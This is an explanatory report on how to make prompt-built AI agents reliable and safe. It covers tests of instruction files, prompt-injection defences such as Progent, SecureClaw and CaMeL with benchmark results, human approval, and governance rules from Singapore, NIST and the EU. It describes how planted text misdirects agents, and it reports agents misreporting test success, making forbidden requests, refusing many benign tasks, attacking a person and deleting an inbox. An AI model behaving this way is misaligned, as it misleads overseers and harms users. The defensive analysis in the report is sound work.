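*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with two agents. The study was small, and Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting an effect as large as 30 points. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents failed because they wrote faulty code, not because they lacked a fact that a file could have supplied.

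The evidence on whether instruction files save tokens and time is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents with a file produced about 20% fewer output tokens on average and finished about 20% sooner. The content of the file may explain part of the difference. One file in Khatri's study included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code then ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. A file with instructions to test more would have the opposite effect.

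Adding a sensible rule can also harm one agent's work while barely affecting others'. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file in which two rules conflicted. One required idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request (such as a payment) from taking effect twice, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the hidden tests reflected Dhuri's own reading of the conflict and each agent ran each task only once.

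According to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), agents also comply unevenly with real instruction files. They follow instructions more often than not, but they follow some consistently and others never. A few runs should expose a rule that never works, which the builder can then rewrite or enforce.

Instructions can also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded as a command but describes how the code looked when somebody wrote the line. The agent software presents the file as instructions, while the model receives the current code only as the output of a tool. In the same way, an old returns period in Maria's prompt could outweigh the new one on her website.

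Automatic prompt optimisers can reduce the work of rewriting prompts, but they need a scored set of test cases and can improve only what those cases measure. If the set contains no gift vouchers, the optimiser may choose a prompt that handles vouchers worse. A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better instructions. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave two weaker models files written by stronger ones, success rose by 2% on SWE-bench Lite but fell by 3% on the new tasks. Those files came from a single request to a model and were not optimised against test scores.

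### Tests after every change

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it. A builder may therefore not notice a broken rule without a test.

Developers have often kept poor records of their prompts. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software projects and found that developers had mentioned only 21.9% of them in the notes that accompany each change. Some changes introduced contradictions. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends treating prompts like program code, with version control, a change log, a record of compatible model versions, and automatic comparisons of the results. The benefits of these proposals have not yet been measured.

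Maria could store each version of her prompt with the name of the model, write down the right decision for each of her saved test emails, and rerun the set several times whenever she changes the prompt or the model. She should check the agent's actual payments and emails, not its own summary. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Dhuri's Codex agent reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but it failed more than half of the hidden tests.

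In the example of the agent that tidies files, 300 clean test runs still allowed a true failure rate of 1%. This limit comes from the chance of a clean result, which is (1 − p)³⁰⁰ if the true rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With no violations in 300 runs, we can rule out violation rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The upper limit after n clean runs is approximately 3/n, which gives 3% for 100 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

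The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the agent's real work. If Maria runs one email 300 times, she learns little about how the agent handles other emails. Comparing two prompts also takes many different cases. Khatri estimates that a study would need 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

Cartagena and Teixeira's runs cost less than a cent each in model fees, so 300 similar runs would cost about $2. Maria's time is the larger burden, because only she can say which decisions are right for her shop. At one minute per email, a set of 300 would take her five hours.

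### Rules outside the model

Tests can show that a model breaks a rule, but they don't prevent it. Many builders already restrict their agents to reading data or run them in sandboxes. Both practices follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task requires.

*The Same Zero* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while planted text tries to misdirect them:

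| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Firmer wording in the prompt | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| Code that checks recipients | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Only tools chosen in advance | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Better wording stopped more than half of the attacks with no measurable downside. The check in code stopped more, but it was both too strict and too loose. It allowed payments only to six known bank accounts, so it blocked a legitimate payment to a new landlord. It also missed email recipients, because it checked a field called `recipient` while the email tool used `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`.

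Dhuri put a similar gate, with no model in it, in front of a simulated service. Agents made 11 forbidden requests across 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked them all. The agents had the rules file in two of those steps and not in the other three, which is too few to tell whether the file made a difference. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rules file at these boundaries without the gate.

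Researchers have also developed policy languages for such checks, similar to the one AWS uses. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds a threshold, the software must ask the user to confirm it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that specify which tools an agent may call and what values it may pass to them. The software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then checks each change, and any that would allow a new action needs approval. Changes that only tighten the rules take effect automatically. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without a significant loss of completed tasks, according to its developers.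 Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

Progent's guarantee depends on the quality of its rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that Progent doesn't check what an agent writes in its replies. Hostile text could also lead the drafting model to propose looser rules. The approval step is meant to catch this, but Progent can be set to approve every change automatically.

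### A $500 refund, layer by layer

Suppose a customer writes to Harbour Lamps to say that all four lamps in order 1207 arrived broken, and asks for her $500 back. Maria's prompt tells the agent to email Maria before issuing a refund, but the model skips that step and writes `issue_refund(order_id=1207, amount=500)`. The written rule has failed, and the system now checks the call against the enforced rules.

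The shop's program has already matched the customer to her order and gives the agent access to that order alone. This stops refunds on other people's orders, but not on order 1207, which is hers. A Progent-style rule then allows `issue_refund` only up to the price paid. It would block a refund of $5,000 but allows one of $500. Finally, an AgentSpec-style rule applies. Its trigger is a refund, its condition is a total above $100, and its response is to ask Maria.

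The approval must cover only this refund. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) shows how to ensure this, using the example of an agent that sends an invoice to a manager. The agent proposes the email, and a policy program outside the model approves that exact request. A separate program, the only one able to send email, checks that the request hasn't changed and that the approval is recent and unused. With the same checks, Maria's approval of a $500 refund for order 1207 would not work for $600, another order, or a second payment.

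The payment program also has a daily spending limit, say $1,000, which caps the damage from many small refunds that need no approval. Finally, the agent runs in a sandbox without the payment password, so it can't pay the customer by another route. The sandbox doesn't stop the agent from making a permitted payment that is a bad idea.

If Maria approves, the customer receives $500. None of these layers has established whether the lamps were broken, so a lie still works if it convinces Maria.

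With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, SecureClaw reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.6%. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. The system also hides private data from the agent, so the approval step did not cause all of this loss.

### Separating instructions from outside data

Enforced rules limit what a misled model can do. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, instead aims to prevent outside text from choosing the agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

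1. A planning model reads the trusted request, but no outside data, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, it passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and only returns a value, such as an order number.
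4. The interpreter stores the value with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with security policies and allows or refuses the call.

At Harbour Lamps, the trusted request would be Maria's, and the customers' emails would be outside data. The planning model might write:

```
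email = next_email()
claim = quarantined_model("Find the order number and reason", email)
order = read_orders(claim.order_id)
if claim.reason == "damaged" and order.price <= 100:
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
else:
    ask_owner(order, claim.reason)
```

An email that tells the agent to send out the customer list has no effect, because the program contains no such step. But an email can still make the quarantined model return a false reason or another customer's order number. A policy could refuse order numbers that don't belong to the sender, but it couldn't detect a false reason.

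Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised ones:

| Model | Successful attacks: without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed: without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
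| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The completion rates cover 97 harmless tasks, except Fable 5's, which cover only 45 because they exclude the many tasks it refused. Most of the margins of error are 7 to 10 points.

The two strongest models lost the least, but they also had the least to gain. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points of task success in exchange for protection against attacks that never worked on it. CaMeL can still be useful for such models because it blocks attacks nobody has tried yet, a benefit the benchmark can't measure because its attacks are fixed. Determined attackers have broken every leading model in open competitions. The loss also varies by task. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only 5 points while Fable 5 lost 21.

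Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. If Maria writes "do what the supplier asks in today's email", the model can't know which steps to include. An ordinary agent would read the email and then choose its steps, but that also makes it vulnerable.

These tests left out the policies in step 5, which can reduce the number of tasks a system completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that a similar system completed 15 of 21 office-chat tasks without such policies but only 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls.

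The few attacks that still succeeded in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues worked because one agent copied outside text into its instructions for another, which then treated the text as trusted. When the researchers sent instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, but GPT-5.5's task success fell further, to 66.0%.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. It could reject a plan that pays a large refund before asking for approval, and identify the path that breaks the rule so that the planning model can repair the plan. CaMeL would detect the problem only when the program reached the payment.

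AgentDojo may understate how much all these defences reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o without a defence completed roughly half of them, about the same share as on AgentDojo, but it completed far fewer with any of the tested defences. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo and 53.4% on AgentDyn.

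### Simpler designs

A builder who doesn't need a general-purpose agent can choose a more restricted design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six such designs. They follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

| Design | How it works | What it gives up | Remaining risk |
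|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads the results | Requests nobody foresaw | A wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | New steps based on that data | Altered content, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Open-ended answers | A document can misrepresent itself |
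| Dual model | The planning model handles outside values without seeing them | Decisions that depend on reading them | False values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Steps the program didn't anticipate | False values |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Details from the message | The message still influences the first action |

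For a furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector or context minimisation, since the main threat is the customer's own message. Maria could have the model sort each email into "damaged", "returned" or "other", and leave the rest to code. This would be cheap and hard to hijack, but it is closer to a workflow than an agent. It would also send the rambling three-paragraph email to Maria, though handling such emails was one reason to use an agent. The paper analyses these trade-offs but does not measure them.

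### Rules that code cannot check

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. Only 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. A built-in control can enforce "do not run rails credentials" because the rule names an exact command, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets or tokens" because it doesn't inspect what the agent saves.

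Software could still enforce some of the other 84% to 96%. A builder could add a program that scans for passwords, for example. But some rules depend on facts that the software can't access, such as whether somebody gave permission in a meeting, and others need judgement, like Maria's rule about damaged lamps.

### Tired approvers

Difficult decisions often go to a person, whose attention is limited. If Maria's agent handled 2,000 requests a day and 5% were for more than $100, she would have to approve 100 refunds a day, or about one every five minutes over an eight-hour day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They add that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

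Tallam and Miller suggest matching the check to the risk. Reading public data would need no approval, changing something in the user's own files would need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need more than one form of approval. This would help someone whose agent mostly sorts files more than it would help Maria, whose approvals are all for payments. She could raise the limit to $300 and read fewer requests more carefully, but each undetected mistake would then cost more. To choose the limit sensibly, she would need to know how often she approves bad requests, which she could find out by mixing a few known false claims into her queue.

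### Safe defaults

Adding a test set, a refund limit, an approval button and a sandbox has turned Maria's half-page prompt into a small software project. It has lost much of the ease that attracted her to a prompt-built agent, and a builder without a programmer might skip the protections altogether.

Agent-building products could restore much of it, because many shops need the same protections. A ready-made refund tool could come with a spending limit, access to one customer's orders at a time, and an approval button that the model can't press. Maria would only have to enter the $100. The product could also turn her written rules into draft policies, as Progent does. She would have to check them, because translation can easily change a rule, as it did with the AWS policy that refused a refund of exactly $500.

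Yan proposes that products label each written rule as either enforced by a control or advisory. Maria would then see that the $100 limit is enforced and that "Don't discuss other customers' orders" depends on the model. The label wouldn't make the second rule any stronger, but it would help her decide where to focus her testing.

Safe defaults can't supply a builder's test cases, and they may not fit her business. A payment tool that blocks every new recipient will frustrate a user who has just moved house, and the user may turn the protection off. Researchers could test whether safe defaults work by randomly giving new builders either a protected or an open version of the same product. They would then compare unauthorised payments, valid refunds, and the number of builders who switched the protections off.

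## What governance proposals ask of builders and platforms

Safe defaults and approval buttons protect people only if someone is responsible for providing them. That could be the person who writes the prompt, their employer, the company that runs the agent-building platform, the model's developer, or the state. Researchers and governments have proposed duties for all five, but most of these proposals are voluntary. Binding rules written specifically for AI mostly cover a few sensitive uses and the largest models. Older laws that don't mention agents, such as data protection laws, also apply to them.

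Two early papers set out most of the ideas, though neither tested its proposals. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI divided responsibility among the model's developer, the "system deployer" who builds and runs the agent, and the user. They suggested seven practices, including human approval for important actions, a way to trace each agent to somebody, and a reliable way to switch it off. They also wanted at least one person or organisation to answer for every uncompensated harm that an agent directly causes. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and warned that these could threaten privacy and give too much power to whoever holds the data.

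### The person who writes the prompt

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has produced one of the most detailed government guides, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, 1.5, dates from May and takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law, which describes the January version, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

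IMDA advises builders to withhold a tool from an agent rather than write an instruction not to use it. If a limit depends on the model's compliance, builders should add monitoring or human review. For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends giving the agent separate credentials and advises against installing it on a device with sensitive data. Before relying on a restriction, the builder should test it by telling the agent to do something it forbids.

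Builders can also work from lists of known dangers. In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a top ten for agents. The first three risks are that attackers redirect an agent's goal, that tools are misused and that access rights are abused. This list is voluntary too, and experts ranked the risks by judgement, not by a count of incidents. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency recommends taint tracing, in which a builder maps every route that untrusted text can take through a system. For Maria's agent, the map would start at the shop's email address and end at `issue_refund`.

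Tests of engineering remedies support the advice to prefer enforced rules. It is much less clear that publishing this advice changes what amateurs do, because few people will read a framework of about 50 pages before making an agent in ten minutes.

### The employer

An agent register lists an organisation's agents, what each may do and who answers for it. IMDA recommends that one central system issue all agents' identities and permissions, so that the organisation can notice anomalies and remove agents it no longer needs. The research firm Gartner also recommends an inventory that includes unsanctioned agents, as well as rules on who may build and share agents, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Gartner Predicts AI Agent Sprawl and Outlines Prevention Steps*.

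The entry for Maria's agent might list her name, the agent's purpose, its three tools and the $100 limit. It should also give the model and the version of the prompt.

IMDA allows an organisation to tie an agent to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A department usually outlasts any one employee's time at the organisation, but its members may each assume that someone else is watching the agent. A supervising agent can't be legally responsible, so the chain of responsibility still has to end with a person or an organisation.

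Some companies vary the controls with the risk. The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, distinguishes five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, while those at the highest need software that enforces policies as they run. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests into three groups:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
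|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request with the user, subject to audits every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Dayos reports that the agent replaced a ticketing system that had cost $121,000 a year in licences. It gives no error rate, so we can't tell whether the three groups prevented any harm. Its classification of password resets as fully reversible is also debatable, because if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can't undo what the impostor reads.

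Only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents, according to Gartner figures that Mousicos reports. This measures their confidence, not how well their governance works. A company could test its register of agents more directly by having a few employees create 20 harmless agents without telling the IT department, then checking how many appear in the register a month later.

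### The platform

Platforms can keep records more easily than most employers can, because every agent made with their product passes through their software. They could attach an identifier to each agent and log what it does.

An agent identifier is a label that other systems can check. If a customer's shopping agent writes to Harbour Lamps, the shop's program could use the identifier to establish that the sender is an agent, which company runs it and whom it acts for. To prevent forgery, the issuer signs the identifier with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature with a matching public key.

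Many agents use the login of the person who started them. If Maria's agent did this, the shop's records would list its refunds as hers. IMDA therefore recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity and recording whether it acted independently or for a particular user.

There is still no common standard for such identities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It might become the most consequential federal initiative yet for autonomous AI, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In a concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's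 *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

According to NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency had published a summary of the comments by mid-November but was still collecting feedback on the project's scope. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which NIST now uses where the concept paper had "AI".) In a post based on the comments, NIST said that many of the problems had existed in identity management for decades. NIST (2026) has also drafted a classification of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December. Forkast (2026) reports that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by the middle of the year. In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified way to establish agents' identity across its own agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs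 for AI Agents* (2026).

Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that even a perfect identifier would let a shop establish who an agent is, but not whether to give it access. An honest customer's agent may have picked up a hostile instruction from a web page and still have a valid identifier.

Identifying an agent can also expose the person behind it. Flanagan (2026) raises this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a November meeting of the internet's main standards body. If an agent had a permanent identifier, shops could combine their records of everything it had bought for a customer. A new identifier for each task would prevent this, but it would also stop Harbour Lamps from recognising an agent that had already made 20 false claims. As a compromise, the platform could keep the record of who owns the agent private and reveal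 it only through a legal process, much as governments do with car number plates. This might have helped Scott Shambaugh, who was attacked by an agent whose owner remained anonymous, but an owner who runs open-source software at home could leave the identifier out.

An activity log for Maria's agent would record each request, tool call and approval, along with the version of the prompt in use. It should be stored where the agent can't edit it. The log can help establish whether an instruction was missing or the model ignored it, which was unclear in several of the incidents from 2025 and 2026. However, it doesn't stop a wrong refund, and it creates another store of customers' data that someone could steal.

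### Disclosure of system prompts

People who deal with an agent may want to read its instructions as well as know who runs it. Neumann and colleagues asked 109 people about this, after showing them extracts from real prompts by Anthropic and xAI:

| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| Want transparency about system prompts, at least in some situations | 89% |
| Consider security risks a valid argument against publishing prompts | 73% |
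| Consider possible misuse a valid argument against it | 57% |
| Want some influence over prompts | 79% |
| Want to edit prompts without restriction | 8% |

The 89% includes 21% who said it depended on the situation. Some of them wanted to see the prompt when a system gave medical, legal or financial advice, or when it refused an innocent request. The most popular format was the complete prompt, at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. About 60% wanted the information when they first used a system, and 55% wanted it when the system was updated.

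The study recorded preferences about chat systems, and respondents didn't have to give up anything to get transparency, so it doesn't show how many people would read a prompt or understand its effects. The nine Anthropic prompts in the researchers' collection averaged 11,714 characters, or about four pages. A better test of usefulness would show a prompt to half the participants and check whether they predict the system's behaviour more accurately than the other half.

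The results suggest that Maria could sensibly publish a summary of her prompt. Customers could read the conditions for a refund and learn that a person decides some cases, without seeing the $100 threshold that would help a fraudster. Keeping the whole prompt secret may not work anyway, since more than 90% of the custom GPTs tested in a 2025 study revealed theirs. But a published prompt is not a guarantee, because the agent may break its rules.

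The law rarely requires anyone to publish prompts. Neumann and colleagues mention government requirements that AI vendors disclose prompts for compliance purposes, but these requirements don't give Maria's customers a right to read her prompt. Some companies, including xAI, publish their prompts voluntarily.

### The model developer

Maria can't examine the model she uses, so she depends on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products, with six categories of information that include safety and evaluation. For 25 of the 30, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about tests by outsiders. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but builders can't use unpublished results to choose between products.

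IMDA advises companies to ask suppliers for details of an agent's capabilities and data handling, and for features such as logs of tool calls. If a supplier refuses, the company should restrict the agent's access or choose another supplier. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard contract.

Model developers face more binding rules than most builders. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required them to document general-purpose models and give information to companies that build on them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All covered developers must generally report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

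The California law mainly covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A refund agent that leaks customers' addresses falls far below this threshold. Builders may still benefit if the law leads developers to make safer models, but it doesn't require anyone to check Maria's prompt or tools.

### Can a prompt make someone a provider?

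The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns most duties to providers and deployers, which it defines without referring to prompts. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

If Harbour Lamps were in the EU, it would be a deployer because it uses the agent in its business. It might also be a provider, since Maria decided what the agent was for and put it into service under the shop's name. She could argue that the platform had already provided the system and that she had only configured it.

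The answer has little practical effect for a refund agent. The main duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under Maria's prompt, the agent signs every email "Harbour Lamps", which doesn't show customers that it is an AI. She could fix this by adding one sentence to the prompt.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using it to select job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider. These include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and registration in an EU database. A company could therefore take on these duties by writing a prompt that begins "Rank these applicants", even if nobody has written any code. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people.

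Writing a prompt does not make anyone the provider of the underlying model, because it involves no training. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI in August 2026. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and member states both backed moving the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. So there is little evidence so far about whether the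 high-risk duties work.

### An agent for 500 colleagues

Suppose Daniel, who works in finance at a large European company, uses the company's office software to make an agent that answers questions about expenses. He writes half a page of instructions and connects the folder of past claims. This takes ten minutes. He then shares the agent with 500 colleagues.

Daniel made the agent as part of his job, so the legal duties fall mainly on the company:

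| Rule or record | Does it apply? | Who might learn about the agent from it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes, because the claims contain personal data | The privacy team, if somebody tells it |
| AI Act: people must know they are dealing with an AI | Yes, but it is probably obvious here | The 500 users |
| AI Act: high-risk rules | No, unless the agent evaluates staff, for example | Readers of the EU database |
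| Singapore's framework | Only as voluntary advice | The IT department, if it keeps a register |
| California's frontier law | No, it covers the model's developer | Nobody |
| The platform's own records | Yes | The platform, and administrators who look |

The platform is the only organisation certain to have a record of Daniel's agent. His employer can find the agent if its administrators have access to the platform's records and check them. If Daniel had used a personal account with another service, the employer might have no record of the agent.

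Sharing also creates an access problem. If the agent opens the folder with Daniel's login, any of the 500 colleagues could ask it about a manager's hotel bills. IMDA advises people not to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Daniel would comply with that rule, because he is allowed to read every claim. To protect the claims, the platform would have to check the permissions of the person asking as well as the builder's. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that serve several people with different permissions.

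If the agent did reveal the claims, the company might have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the breach. The AI Act's separate duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems. An accident like Summer Yue's deleted inbox would normally fall outside both rules, because she was using the agent on her own emails. Voluntary reporting to a public database could cover such cases, though these databases already depend heavily on what owners choose to reveal.

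### The case against heavier duties

Compliance can take longer than building the agent. If registering an agent and assessing its risks took two hours, Daniel would spend 12 times as long on the paperwork as on building the agent. BBVA staff had made more than 20,000 custom GPTs. The same procedure would take 40,000 hours there, or about 24 years of full-time work, most of it spent on GPTs that hardly anyone uses.

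Supporters of registration can reply that most of it could be automated. The platform already records who made an agent, which tools it has and how many people can open it. It could register every agent without asking the builder anything, and require a review only when someone shares an agent widely or connects it to payments or confidential data. If BBVA reviewed only the 4,000 GPTs that staff used frequently, the work would fall to 8,000 hours. But frequency of use alone is a poor measure of danger, because an agent that runs once a year can still delete a database.

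Strict rules may also lead employees to hide their agents. Gartner's Max Goss warns that employees will get around attempts to block or restrict tools, according to Mousicos. This is plausible, since Reco's data suggest that many AI tools already operate without IT oversight, but neither source shows that stricter companies have more hidden agents. The warning also applies more to bans than to automatic registration. Daniel might switch to a personal account if every shared agent had to wait three weeks for approval, but automatic registration gives him no reason to.

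Another objection is that existing law already covers much of the harm. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Data protection law also applies to agents that handle personal data. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that France's data protection authority has published a note on agents and that its British and Spanish counterparts have commented on them. EU law already requires most large companies to keep records of how they process personal data, so a separate register of agents could duplicate part of that work.

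The overlap is a good reason to combine the two records, but it doesn't make registers redundant. The passenger could show the tribunal what the chatbot had told him, but if Daniel's agent revealed someone's expenses to a colleague, that person might never find out, and the company couldn't investigate an agent it didn't know it had. Data protection records also describe categories of data and purposes, so they could be complete without naming the agent's model or who can change its prompt.
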